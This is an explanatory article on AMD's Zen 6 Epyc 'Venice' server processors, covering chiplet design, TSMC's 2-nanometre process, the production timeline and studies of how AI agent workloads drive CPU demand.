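# AMD's Zen 6 Epyc "Venice" server processors

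## Server processors and AMD's Epyc line before Venice

On 10 November 2026, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a Californian chip designer, made its first server processors with Zen 6 cores generally available. They belong to the Epyc 9006 series, codenamed Venice, and the largest has 256 cores and runs 512 threads at once, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026). Two days later, *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* (Gibson, 2026) reported that server makers were shipping machines with the new chips.

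### What a server processor does

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and its central processing unit (CPU) is the chip that runs its programs. A busy online shop's web server, for example, can receive requests from thousands of browsers within the same second. For each request, the program has to check who the customer is, look up a price, perhaps ask a database how many items are left, and encrypt and send the reply. Two requests seldom take the same path through the code, and a customer is waiting for each reply. In its launch slides for Venice, AMD (2026) lists web serving, gateways, caching, applications and databases as the work of general-purpose servers.

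A graphics processing unit (GPU) suits work that applies the same arithmetic to very large blocks of numbers at once, such as drawing an image or running an AI model. The shop's requests involve little of that arithmetic and many small decisions. In a white paper on Venice, AMD (2026) describes much of the work that stays on CPUs even in AI systems as "latency-sensitive, branch-heavy, I/O-bound". The same terms describe the shop's work, because the answer has to come quickly, the program keeps choosing between paths, and much of the time goes on moving data in and out.

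A core is a unit of the processor that carries out instructions independently of other cores, so a chip with more cores can work on more requests at once. When a request has to wait for a reply from the database, the operating system sets it aside and gives the core another. Waits for data from memory are far too short for the operating system to do this. Simultaneous multithreading makes use of these short waits by having each core hold two streams of instructions, called threads, and carry on with one when the other stalls. Each core therefore appears to software as two processors, but performance falls well short of doubling because both threads use the same circuits.

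A core's speed on a single request depends on its clock speed (ticks per second, in gigahertz) multiplied by its instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions it completes in each tick. A core that runs at 4 GHz and averages two instructions per tick completes eight billion a second, and a 10 percent rise in either number raises that total by 10 percent. Chip makers quote two clock speeds, base and boost. In its release for the generation before Venice, AMD (2024) defines boost as the highest frequency a chip can reach on "a bursty workload", and warns that heat and the type of work affect whether the chip reaches and sustains that speed. A shop that keeps every core busy all evening may therefore not get the boost speed.

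Main memory is slow compared with the cores, so the processor keeps recently used data in caches on the chip. The largest, the L3 cache, serves a group of cores. An online shop's server will probably find the price of a bestseller there, but it has to fetch the price of an obscure spare part from memory. That data travels over memory channels, which are separate paths between the processor and the memory modules. More channels carry more data per second, so adding cores without adding channels leaves less bandwidth for each core.

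The processor sits in a socket on the server's circuit board. The socket's contacts limit how many memory channels the processor can use and how much power it can draw, so a new socket usually requires a new board. Many servers have two sockets, which doubles the cores and memory channels but not the connections to other devices. In an overview of the Epyc 9005 architecture, AMD (2025) explains that each processor in a typical pair uses 64 of its 128 PCIe lanes, which otherwise connect to GPUs, drives and network cards, to communicate with the other processor.

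Thermal design power, or TDP, is the power in watts that a processor's cooling must handle. With Venice, AMD replaced the term with "Default CPU Power", which AMD (2026) defines as the total power that the processor's compute and I/O dies consume for the stated performance target. AMD treats the two as comparable, but their definitions differ, so comparisons of watts between Venice and the previous generation are slightly uncertain.

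Every processor has an instruction set, the list of commands it can execute. AMD and Intel build server processors for the x86 set. Nvidia's newest server processor, Vera, uses the rival Arm set, and a program compiled for one does not run directly on the other. AMD argues that moving away from x86 can require source-code changes, new certification, new performance tests and a period of running both systems side by side. It also argues that in large codebases many of the problems turn up outside the application, in build files, drivers and monitoring tools. AMD has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells x86 chips. The difficulties are real for a bank with decades of old software, but much smaller for a company whose programs already run on both instruction sets.

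### Why AMD builds processors from chiplets

AMD assembles each large Epyc from chiplets, small separate dies in one package, rather than putting the whole processor on one piece of silicon. The cores and their L3 cache sit on core complex dies, or CCDs. These surround a central I/O die, which connects the processor to memory and other devices. When a core needs data that its L3 cache lacks, the request crosses to the I/O die and goes out over a memory channel, and the data comes back the same way.

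Part of the case for small dies is that they reduce waste. Silicon wafers always have some flaws, and as AMD (2025) points out in a white paper on the Epyc 9005 chips, a flaw in a small die wastes less silicon than a flaw in a large one. The 16-core CCD in the previous generation measures 5.7 by 14.83 millimetres, or about 85 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD 16-core Zen 5c die shots show long, narrow CCX*. Suppose a wafer has room for 700 such dies and has 30 flaws at random spots. The flaws would ruin about 29 dies, or 4 percent. If the same wafer held 80 dies, each eight times as large, the same 30 flaws would ruin about 25, or close to a third.

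Chiplets also let AMD use different manufacturing processes for different parts of a processor. Cores benefit from the smaller, more efficient transistors of the newest process. The I/O die sends signals to memory modules and other devices, which takes more energy than arithmetic does, and AMD makes it on an older, larger process. In the Epyc 9005 series, the cores use 4-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, while the I/O die remains at 6 nanometres, as in the previous generation. AMD can therefore move the cores to a new process without redesigning the rest of the processor for it.

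AMD can also make many models from a few parts by changing the number and type of CCDs. The Epyc 9175F has only 16 cores, but AMD spreads them over 16 CCDs with one active core on each. Every core gets 32 MB of L3 cache to itself, and the heat spreads out, which allows higher clock speeds. The Epyc 9135 also has 16 cores but only 64 MB of L3 cache in total, the amount on two CCDs. AMD lists the 9175F at $4,256 and the 9135 at $1,214. The 9175F makes sense for customers who pay software licence fees per core and want as much performance as possible from each.

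The design limits performance in some ways. CCDs communicate with one another only through the I/O die, and a large L3 figure is the sum of separate pools, so 512 MB may mean sixteen pools of 32 MB. According to AMD, a core also reaches the memory controllers in its own quarter of the processor sooner than those in the diagonally opposite quarter or in a second processor. Operators can divide the processor into two or four regions so that software keeps its data close to the cores that use it. On some models, AMD gives each CCD two links to the I/O die instead of one, which doubles the bandwidth between them. These limits have little effect on the web shop, whose requests are largely independent, but they have more effect on a program in which all the cores constantly exchange data.

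### Epyc from 2017 to 2024

AMD launched the first Epyc processors on 20 June 2017 and said that HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers had servers ready that day (AMD, 2017). xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* describes the AMD of that time as a challenger that went after hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and the AMD of 2026 as a supplier to many markets. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* puts AMD's share of server processor revenue at 46 percent by the Venice launch.

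| Year | Codename | Core design | Most cores | Socket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Naples | Zen | 32 | SP3 |
| 2019 | Rome | Zen 2 | 64 | SP3 |
| 2021 | Milan | Zen 3 | 64 | SP3 |
| 2022 | Genoa | Zen 4 | 96 | SP5 |
| 2023 | Bergamo | Zen 4c | 128 | SP5 |
| 2024 | Turin | Zen 5 / Zen 5c | 128 / 192 | SP5 |

Naples already consisted of several dies, each with both cores and I/O circuits. Rome separated the CCDs from the I/O die and doubled the core count. Milan introduced a new core but did not increase the core count. AMD then changed the socket for Genoa. AMD's *Offering Unmatched Performance, Leadership Energy Efficiency and Next-Generation Architecture* (2022) announced Genoa's general availability on 10 November 2022, four years to the day before Venice.

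AMD also began to offer two sizes of core in the fourth generation. Bergamo used Zen 4c, a compact version of Zen 4, and reached 128 cores with eight CCDs, while Genoa needed twelve for 96. Bergamo had less cache and a lower top clock speed, which AMD lists as 3.15 GHz against Genoa's 4.4 GHz. Each Bergamo CCD holds two groups of eight cores, with only 16 MB of L3 cache per group. For simulation and chip design, which benefit from large caches, AMD stacked extra cache on the full-size CCDs, giving a 96-core processor more than 1 GB of L3 cache.

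### Turin, the baseline for Venice

Turin, the Epyc 9005 series, went on sale on 10 October 2024, and AMD measures most of Venice's gains against it. The range runs from 8 cores at $527 to 192 cores at $14,813, with two top models, one for each size of core. Turin fits the same SP5 socket as Genoa, so some owners of older servers could upgrade without a new board. The figures below come from AMD's launch release and its architecture papers. Prices are per chip in orders of a thousand.

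| | Epyc 9965 | Epyc 9755 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores and threads | 192 Zen 5c, 384 threads | 128 Zen 5, 256 threads |
| CCDs | 12, with 16 cores each | 16, with 8 cores each |
| L3 cache | 384 MB | 512 MB |
| Base and boost clock | 2.25 and 3.7 GHz | 2.7 and 4.1 GHz |
| TDP | 500 W | 500 W |
| Memory channels | 12 | 12 |
| Price | $14,813 | $12,984 |

The two cores share the same logic design, but Zen 5c packs it into less space. At the same 500 watts per processor, each Zen 5c core gets about 2.6 watts, against 3.9 for Zen 5. The SPECrate benchmark runs many copies of a set of programs at once and measures how much work the whole machine completes. In the published results for whole-number arithmetic that AMD cites, a server with two 9965s scores 3,000 and one with two 9755s scores 2,720, so 50 percent more cores yield about 10 percent more work. Our web shop would serve more customers at once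 on the 9965, but an individual page would probably load sooner on the 9755.

AMD put the IPC gain of Zen 5 over Zen 4 at 17 percent for business and cloud software, and at 37 percent for AI and scientific computing. These are averages from AMD's own tests, with both chips fixed at 3 GHz and one core active per CCD. The Turin machine also had faster memory, at 6,000 million transfers per second (MT/s) against 4,800, which may account for part of the gain.

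AMD's documents give slightly different memory speeds for Turin. The white paper lists a top speed of 6,400 MT/s. Each channel moves 8 bytes per transfer, so twelve channels carry 12 × 8 × 6,400 million bytes, or 614 GB, per second, which matches AMD's published figure. The architecture overview, dated a month later, lists 6,000 MT/s, which works out to 576 GB per second. AMD ran its launch benchmarks at the lower speed even with modules rated for the higher one, so the higher figure is best read as a maximum.

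Even at its maximum memory speed, the 192-core Turin had less memory bandwidth per core than the 96-core Genoa. Genoa's twelve channels at 4,800 MT/s provided 4.8 GB/s per core. Turin provided 3.2 GB/s, a third less, because AMD doubled the number of cores while the SP5 socket still had only twelve channels. For Venice, AMD moved its largest models to a new socket, SP7, which has sixteen channels.

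## Moving to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, April 2025 to May 2026

SP7's sixteen memory channels let AMD supply more cores with data, but more cores also use more power. Turin's 192 cores already shared 500 watts. To add a third more cores without slowing them down or raising the power by a third, AMD needed transistors that use less energy. It chose N2, the 2-nanometre-class process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes AMD's processor dies.

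### How a nanosheet transistor works

A transistor in a processor is a switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, is separated from the channel by a thin insulating layer. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and lets current through. Without that voltage, the channel should block the current.

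In practice a little current always leaks. Shorter channels leak more because the drain is close enough for its electric field to pull charge through the parts of the channel that the gate controls only weakly. In older chips the gate lay flat on top of the channel and controlled it from one side. Chip makers later stood the channel on edge as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three sides of it. TSMC had used these fin transistors, or FinFETs, since its 16-nanometre process, Dave Lammers notes in Semiconductor Digest. But the foot of the fin still joins the silicon underneath, and the gate's control is weakest there.

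N2 replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets separated by gaps. The gate material fills the gaps, so, according to TechSpot, the gate completely encloses the channel. No part of a sheet is far from the gate, so the drain is much less able to pull charge through when the transistor is off.

Lower leakage reduces the power an idle transistor wastes. Designers can also lower the supply voltage, because the gate needs a smaller change in voltage to turn the channel fully on or off. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the supply from 0.70 to 0.60 volts, for example, saves about 27 percent.

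Tom's Hardware, citing TSMC's conference material, reports that N2 transistors run about 20 percent faster than FinFETs at 0.5 to 0.6 volts, and that standby power at 0.5 volts falls by about 75 percent. These are low voltages for a server processor. A core near its boost clock needs a higher voltage, so the 75 percent figure probably overstates what a busy server would save.

### Why "2 nm" is a label

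The "2" in the name of the process identifies a generation of technology, not the measured length of any part. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) says that the name of A14, the process TSMC plans to introduce after N2, likewise does not mean that every feature measures 1.4 nanometres.

"2-nanometre" is a loose label, as TSMC's own figures show. In the abstract of a 2024 conference paper, listed on TSMC's *Logic* research page, Geoffrey Yeap and colleagues give a density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre for SRAM, the memory used in processor caches. That is roughly 26,000 square nanometres per bit, including a share of the surrounding circuits. A standard SRAM bit uses six transistors, so each takes up, on average, the area of a square about 66 nanometres on each side.

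The paper reports that chip density increased by a factor of just over 1.15. A literal shrink from 3 to 2 nanometres would cut every area to four ninths and fit 2.25 times as many transistors on a chip.

### What TSMC states for speed, power and density

TSMC compares N2 with N3E, one of its 3-nanometre processes. The N2 figures below come from Tom's Hardware. Those for N2P, a faster version of N2 with the same design rules, come from TSMC.

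| Compared with N3E | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density of a mixed chip | Density of logic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 1.15 times | up to 1.2 times |
| N2P | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |

The speed and power figures are alternatives, so a designer can get either the full speed gain or the full power reduction, or some of each. The two rows agree reasonably well. TSMC says N2P is 5 percent faster than N2, so an 18 percent gain for N2P implies about 12 percent for N2, which is within the stated range.

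When AMD announced the first Venice silicon in 2025, it specified TSMC's N2 process. In 2026 it referred only to TSMC's "advanced 2nm process technology", which could mean either version of the process.

The power figure matters most for a chip like Venice. Turin's compact Zen 5c cores already use a 3-nanometre process. If that process performs like N3E and AMD moved the same core to N2 unchanged, each core would need 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, going by TSMC's figures. 256 of these cores would then draw between 93 and 100 percent of the power that 192 draw in Turin, so the saving would be roughly enough to run the extra 64. Any further performance gain has to come from a better core, faster memory or a higher power limit.

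Density helps much less, because even with 1.15 times as many transistors per square millimetre, 256 unchanged cores would need about 16 percent more silicon than Turin's 192. That silicon is also more expensive to make. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang told analysts that equipping a factory for N2 costs substantially more than equipping one to make the same number of 3-nanometre wafers.

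Turin's full-size Zen 5 cores use a 4-nanometre process, so the move to N2 skips a generation for them, and the comparison with N3E understates the gain. All of these numbers come from TSMC's summary of its own process. Yeap and colleagues tested N2 on a chip with more than three billion logic gates, including CPU and GPU blocks, but a finished processor can perform better or worse than a test chip.

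### From tape-out to general availability

AMD announced Venice's progress in stages, and the early stages came before anyone could buy the processor. The names for these stages have no binding definitions, but chip companies generally use them as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Date for Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | The designer sends the final layout to the factory, which makes the masks that print it on silicon | Before 14 April 2025 |
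| Bring-up | Engineers power on the first silicon and run basic tests | Announced 14 April 2025 |
| Sampling | The designer sends early chips to server makers and large customers | Not stated in AMD's production announcements |
| Production ramp | The factory makes dies for sale in rising numbers | Announced 21 May 2026 |
| General availability | Customers at large can order the product | 10 November 2026, for the first group |

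Sampling takes time because server makers use the samples to test circuit boards, cooling and firmware, and software companies use them to find faults in their programs. Early samples may run below the final clock speed. If testing exposes a serious fault in the silicon, the designer may have to change the layout and order new masks, which can add months.

Production increases gradually during a ramp. A wafer on a leading process spends months in the factory, and the dies must then be tested and assembled into a package. AMD announced the Venice ramp less than six months before general availability, so making and assembling the first large batches would have taken much of that time. Customers may still have to wait for delivery when they order after general availability.

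A manufacturing process has its own stages, which are often confused in headlines with those of a product. In risk production, the factory makes wafers before it has finished qualifying the process, and customers accept that some may be unusable. N2 was at this stage when Yeap and colleagues presented it in December 2024. Volume production follows once the factory can make good chips steadily. TSMC reached it with N2 in the last quarter of 2025, and eeNews Europe notes that TSMC's statement referred specifically to two factories, Fab 20 and Fab 22. That date applies to the process and the first chips that used it, and Venice's ramp came later.

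### First silicon, April 2025

On 14 April 2025 AMD announced that it had taped out Venice and brought it up on N2, and that the processor was on track to launch in 2026. The tape-out must have happened some months earlier, because the factory has to make wafers between tape-out and bring-up. AMD had its first silicon at least five months before N2 entered volume production.

AMD spoke of Venice as a whole, but it had only one part of the processor. TechRadar's *Take a peek at what AMD's next generation Venice Zen 6 EPYC* identifies that part as the CCD. TechSpot took the announcement to mean that this die had powered on and passed its first tests. That is good news for a new design on a new kind of transistor, because a fundamental fault would probably have shown up in those tests. A buyer could infer little from the result about final clock speeds or how many working dies each wafer would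 yield.

Yeap and colleagues at TSMC reported that about 90 percent or more of their 256-megabit SRAM test blocks worked. Manufacturers like to test yield with SRAM because its transistors are tightly packed and its faults are easy to locate. A processor core has a far less regular layout, so its yield could be quite different.

### The June and November 2025 previews

AMD gave the first performance figures for Venice in June 2025. It said the processor would have up to 256 cores and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and deliver 70 percent more performance than Turin.

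The new socket's sixteen memory channels reach a bandwidth of 1.64 terabytes per second with memory running at 12,800 million transfers per second, twice Turin's top memory speed. Each of the 256 cores gets 6.4 gigabytes per second, twice as much as each core in the 192-core Turin and a third more than in the 96-core Genoa.

Venice has a third more cores than the 192-core Turin, which would yield 33 percent more work if nothing else changed. To reach the 70 percent figure, each core also has to do about 27 percent more. If N2's power savings are mostly used to run the additional cores, as the earlier estimate suggests, AMD was counting on the Zen 6 design, the memory and the power limit for the rest. The 70 percent figure was a forecast for a chip more than a year from sale, and outside reviewers could not check it until November 2026.

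AMD told investors at its analyst day in November 2025 that Venice was still planned for 2026. In December, a document for software developers gave early details of the Zen 6 core.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January 2026 that N2, the company's 2-nanometre process, had entered high-volume manufacturing in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan, "with good yield". He reported strong demand from makers of smartphone chips as well as from high-performance computing and AI, so Venice would have to share the factories with other chips.

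### The production ramp, May 2026

On 21 May 2026 AMD (2026) announced that production of Venice was ramping up in Taiwan. AMD also said it would use TSMC's 2-nanometre technology for Verano, a follow-on processor in the same Epyc generation. Verano works with LPDDR, a low-power type of memory common in phones and laptops.

AMD did not say how many wafers it had ordered or what share of the dies worked. TSMC's accounts suggest that total 2-nanometre output was still small. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said 2-nanometre chips made up 3 percent of wafer revenue from April to June, compared with 30 percent for 3-nanometre chips. Total revenue was $40.2 billion, so 2-nanometre wafers brought in at most about $1.2 billion from all customers. Huang also said that inventory had grown by seven days' worth, mainly because 2-nanometre production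 was ramping up, which is consistent with TSMC holding many unfinished or unshipped wafers. TSMC expected a steep increase in the second half of the year, when AMD would need chips for its launch.

### How much "first" covers

In April 2025 AMD called Venice the first high-performance computing (HPC) product to be taped out and brought up on TSMC's N2 process. In May 2026 it called Venice the first HPC product to enter production on TSMC's 2-nanometre technology. Both claims compare Venice only with other HPC products.

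HPC, which in everyday use suggests supercomputers, is one of TSMC's revenue categories, alongside smartphones, cars, connected devices and consumer electronics. In the second quarter of 2026, HPC brought in 66 percent of revenue and smartphones 22 percent. AMD's claim therefore excludes phone chips, and another chip was probably in production first. TSMC began volume production of N2 chips by the end of December 2025, nearly five months before AMD announced its ramp. TSMC does not name the customers whose chips it made in that time, but smartphone makers are the obvious candidates. Tom's Hardware already expected N2 chips in smartphones, tablets and PCs in its April 2025 article *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*.

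TSMC has no separate category for PC processors, so they presumably count as HPC, and an earlier PC chip on N2 would contradict AMD's claim. An earlier AI accelerator would too. AMD's MI455X, a GPU for AI servers, also uses TSMC's 2-nanometre technology, according to TechNews' *超微 AI 晶片進擊* (2026), but by AMD's account Venice came first. The claim doesn't cover chips that Intel and Samsung make on competing processes.

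Within those limits, AMD's claim to be first is probably right, though the evidence comes almost entirely from AMD. Wei was quoted in both announcements and did not use the word "first" in either. In 2025 he called AMD "a lead HPC customer", which does not rule out others. Being first on a process does not make a processor faster, so the distinction has little practical value for a buyer.

### The Arizona plan

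In its May 2026 announcement, AMD also mentioned "future plans" to ramp Venice production at TSMC's Arizona site, but gave no date. In April 2025, AMD said it had brought up and validated silicon there for the previous generation, Epyc 9005 "Turin". The site's first factory makes 4-nanometre-class chips. That process suits Turin's full-size cores, but the factory cannot make Venice's core dies without N2.

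TSMC has tried to bring N2 to Arizona sooner. AZ Big Media reported that Wei said in October 2025 that the company was preparing to upgrade its technology there faster because of demand from AI customers. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona investment, bringing the total to $265 billion, partly to build more factories for 2-nanometre and later processes.

TSMC plans to use N2 at its third Arizona factory and aims for volume production there by the end of the decade, according to GeekRadar. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the factory should start to receive equipment in September 2027. Chen expected the second factory to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC plans volume production there in the second half of 2027, about seven to fourteen months later. At roughly the same pace, the third factory would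 start volume production between spring and late 2028.

Venice would then be about two years old. AMD has launched a new main Epyc generation roughly every two years since 2022, so the first Arizona-made Venice chips could arrive at about the same time as Venice's successor. The dies also need packaging, and TSMC only began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026, AMD repeated its plan to make sixth-generation Epyc processors in the state and again gave no date.

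## Why AI agents raised demand for CPUs, 2025 to 2026

When AMD unveiled Venice in July 2026, it marketed the chip mainly for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, running code and reading data. Chatbots had given data centres a reason to buy GPUs, and agents gave them a reason to buy CPUs as well, because most of the tools agents use run on CPUs.

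### One request through a data centre

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date function that fails one of its tests, the request first goes to the harness, a control program that runs on a CPU. The harness combines the request with a description of the available tools and sends this prompt to a server with GPUs. The model processes the prompt there and generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first reply may be just a command to search the code for the function's name.

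Another CPU runs that command in a sandbox, which isolates the agent's code from other customers' files and programs. The harness adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer version back to the GPUs. The agent then opens the file, edits it, installs a missing package, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) also places document retrieval, policy checks and output validation on the CPU side. An agent in a bank or a shop would create more CPU work by querying databases and calling other services over the network.

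These steps take very different amounts of time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed the sandbox steps of one coding task and found that the slowest, a package installation, took 171 times as long as the fastest, a one-line text command. The GPU's share of the work is uneven too. At step 261 of a session from a commercial service, the model processed 166,721 tokens of context to write 151 tokens.

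### Where each processor waits

Within a single request, the GPU and the CPU mostly take turns. While the CPU works, the GPU can handle other customers' requests, but it goes idle when too many agents are running tools or waiting for a CPU core at once.

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of congestion by raising simultaneous coding requests from 64 to 128. The average shell command took 53 percent longer on a 64-core Intel processor and 94 percent longer on Nvidia's 72-core Grace. The model's own time on an Nvidia H200 GPU rose by only 6 percent, so the GPU still had spare capacity when the CPU cores had none.

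The model can also be the slowest part of an agent. Chang and colleagues tested an agent that operates a desktop computer and let the GPU handle four requests at a time instead of one. Each token then took 30 milliseconds instead of 7, and the model replaced the desktop as the slowest part. Extra CPU cores do little for an agent when the model is the slowest part. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent 1.88 times as fast by giving its tools eight cores instead of two. When they made the model take three times as long to reply, the same extra cores made the agent only 1.09 times as fast.

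Faster models therefore make CPUs matter more. At the average split that Choi and colleagues measured, a coding request that lasts 100 seconds spends 39 seconds in tools and 61 in the model. If the model becomes three times as fast, the CPU still does the same work, but the request takes about 59 seconds and the tools account for 66 percent of it.

Using AI models has also become much cheaper relative to renting CPUs. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models that pass at least half of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The cheapest released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest from July 2026 cost 11 cents, while the price of renting CPUs hardly changed. In their runs of a newer version of the test, CPUs and memory made up 16 percent of the total cost with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 34 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74 percent with GPT-6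 Luna.

### How much time and energy agents spend on CPUs

Raj and colleagues made some of the first detailed measurements. They ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one with the Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, the other with Grace and the H200. The time columns below give the share of each request's time spent on tools. Dynamic energy is the energy a chip uses above its idle level. The energy figures come only from the Grace machine.

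| Workload | Main tool | Time, Intel machine | Time, Grace machine | CPU share of dynamic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from 115 GB of text | Exact search | 81–83% | up to 89% | 61% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | Computing molecular shapes | 85% | 88% | 35–60% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% | 42–57% |
| Coding | Shell commands and Python | 25–38% | up to 65% | 10–33% |
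| Mathematics | Outside calculator service | about 12% | about 23% | 11–18% |

The figures at the top of the table are probably higher than most operators would see. Exact search compares a question with every stored passage, while many commercial systems use faster, approximate methods. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so they needed far less GPU time than the largest models do. Two of the five researchers also work at Intel, which sells server processors.

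Tools accounted for up to 65 percent of the coding agent's time on the Grace machine, but the CPU used only 10 to 16 percent of the dynamic energy when the machine handled eight requests or fewer. The CPU's share reached 33 percent at 128 requests.

Later studies also found that the share of time taken by local tools varied widely. Choi and colleagues ran their tools on a cloud machine with 24 cores of an older Epyc and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. Local tools took 62 percent of the time in document retrieval, 39 percent in coding and 10.5 percent in web search, where about half the time was spent waiting for outside web services. Raising the allocation from two cores to eight made retrieval 13 times as fast but web search only 4 percent faster. One of the coding tests slowed down under load mainly because disk writes were backed up, which adding cores would not fix.

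The reported shares of time spent outside the model can also include work that has little to do with tools. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 144 software repair tasks and found that 55 to 60 percent of the time was spent outside the model. Starting the sandbox and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of the total time, while tools took only 13 to 24 percent. Most of the start-up time was spent preparing the sandbox's files, so better software might remove much of it without new processors.

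Time outside the language model isn't always CPU time, because some of the tools that agents use also add to demand for GPUs. Tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model in five of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues tested. In one of the five, an automated research agent, experiments took 90 percent of the time, but some of its sandboxes had their own GPUs. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) compares coding agents with human users on FASRC, a research cluster at Harvard University, and reports that the agents accounted for 29.1 percent of the CPU core-hours and 42.7 percent of the GPU-hours.

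### The three jobs AMD gives CPUs

AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) divides the CPU work into three jobs. In the first, a host CPU in a GPU server prepares data and sends commands to the GPUs. This job needs fast individual cores, because an expensive GPU may sit idle while a single core finishes a small step. It also needs fast connections to the GPUs and plenty of memory bandwidth. For this job, AMD offers clock speeds of up to 5 GHz and PCIe links with twice the previous generation's bandwidth per lane.

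The agent sandbox CPU runs the agents' code, often in a separate server with no GPUs. Thousands of small, unrelated jobs share it, so AMD gives it as many threads as possible. The general-purpose CPU runs the databases, storage and business applications that agents use. It needs a balance of speed, cores, memory and power, much as an online shop's server did before agents existed.

AMD (2026) recommends SP7 models for all three jobs. It also offers models with 8 to 128 cores on SP8, a smaller socket, for smaller sandbox and general-purpose servers. Its LP models, which use low-power memory, are for hosting GPUs in rack-sized AI systems. A fourth family has extra cache and is mainly for scientific and technical computing.

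The division is sensible, but sandboxes also benefit from fast cores. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 recorded command-line tasks on a desktop Intel chip, varying one property at a time, in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. Giving a single agent four cores instead of one made the typical task at most 5 percent faster. Raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made it 15 percent faster for one agent and 34 percent faster for eight agents at once. A 256-core server chip can hold many agents, but each takes longer to finish because the cores have to run more slowly than a desktop chip's.

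### From one CPU per four GPUs to one-to-one

AMD claims that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AI data centres has moved from one-to-four to one-to-one. This ratio counts chips, so it leaves out the growth in cores per chip. A 64-core processor shared by four GPUs provides 16 cores per GPU, while a 256-core Venice paired with one GPU provides 256, so a fourfold change in chips can mean a sixteenfold change in cores. The ratio also depends on whether it counts only host CPUs or includes those in sandbox servers in other racks. The Grace machine that Raj and colleagues used already paired one CPU with one GPU.

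The measurements by Choi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many CPU cores agents need. Suppose a GPU generates text for 100 requests at a time. Coding agents spend about 61 percent of their time generating text, so the GPU serves about 164 active agents. Each agent uses 0.22 of a core on average, so together they need about 36 cores.

| Agents | Share of time in the model | Active agents per GPU | Average cores per agent | Cores per GPU |
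|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 61% | 164 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Web search | about 40% | 247 | 0.14 | 35 |
| Document retrieval | 38% | 263 | 0.86 | 226 |

On these figures, a 256-core processor could serve about seven GPUs' worth of coding agents but just over one GPU's worth of retrieval agents. The figure of 100 requests is an assumption, and doubling it would double the number of cores needed. The estimate also includes no spare capacity for peaks in demand. Still, it suggests that one CPU per GPU is plausible for some agents and far more than others need.

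The number of cores needed depends heavily on how operators allocate them. Giving each coding agent its own core raises the number from 36 to 164, even though most of those cores are idle at any moment. Chang and colleagues examined a day's records from a commercial coding service and found that the typical session was active, running either the model or tools, for only 20 percent of its duration. The sandbox stayed reserved for the rest of the session, often while the agent waited for a person to approve something.

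At least one operator has far more than one CPU per GPU. *SwarmX* (2026) describes a production cluster for agents with several million CPU cores and nearly a thousand GPUs. Adiletta and colleagues put the same cluster at nearly one million cores. Even the lower figure is about 1,000 cores per GPU, equivalent to four of the largest Venice chips. The count includes idle cores, and some agents may use models that run elsewhere, so the cluster is weak evidence of what a typical data centre needs.

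### What "40,000 agents" means

AMD also advertises room for "over 40,000 agents" in a single rack. In footnotes comparing four racks, AMD says it estimated the agent counts from the number of available threads, assuming a "consistent theoretical workload". It adds that real capacity will vary with the model, memory, software and other factors.

| Rack | CPUs | Cores | Power | Cores per kilowatt |
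|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 256 | 22,528 | 185 kW | 122 |
| Supermicro, Turin | 192 | 36,864 | 144 kW | 256 |
| Supermicro, Venice | 168 | 43,008 | 137 kW | 313 |
| Gigabyte, Venice | 192 | 49,152 | 269 kW | 182 |

AMD's table lists 144 processors for the Supermicro Venice rack, but 42 servers with four processors each make 168, and only 168 processors give the total of 43,008 cores. Both Venice racks hold more than 40,000 agents if each agent gets one core. At one agent per thread, the Supermicro rack, the smaller of the two, would hold 86,016, so the headline figure of 40,000 effectively counts cores, although the footnotes refer to threads.

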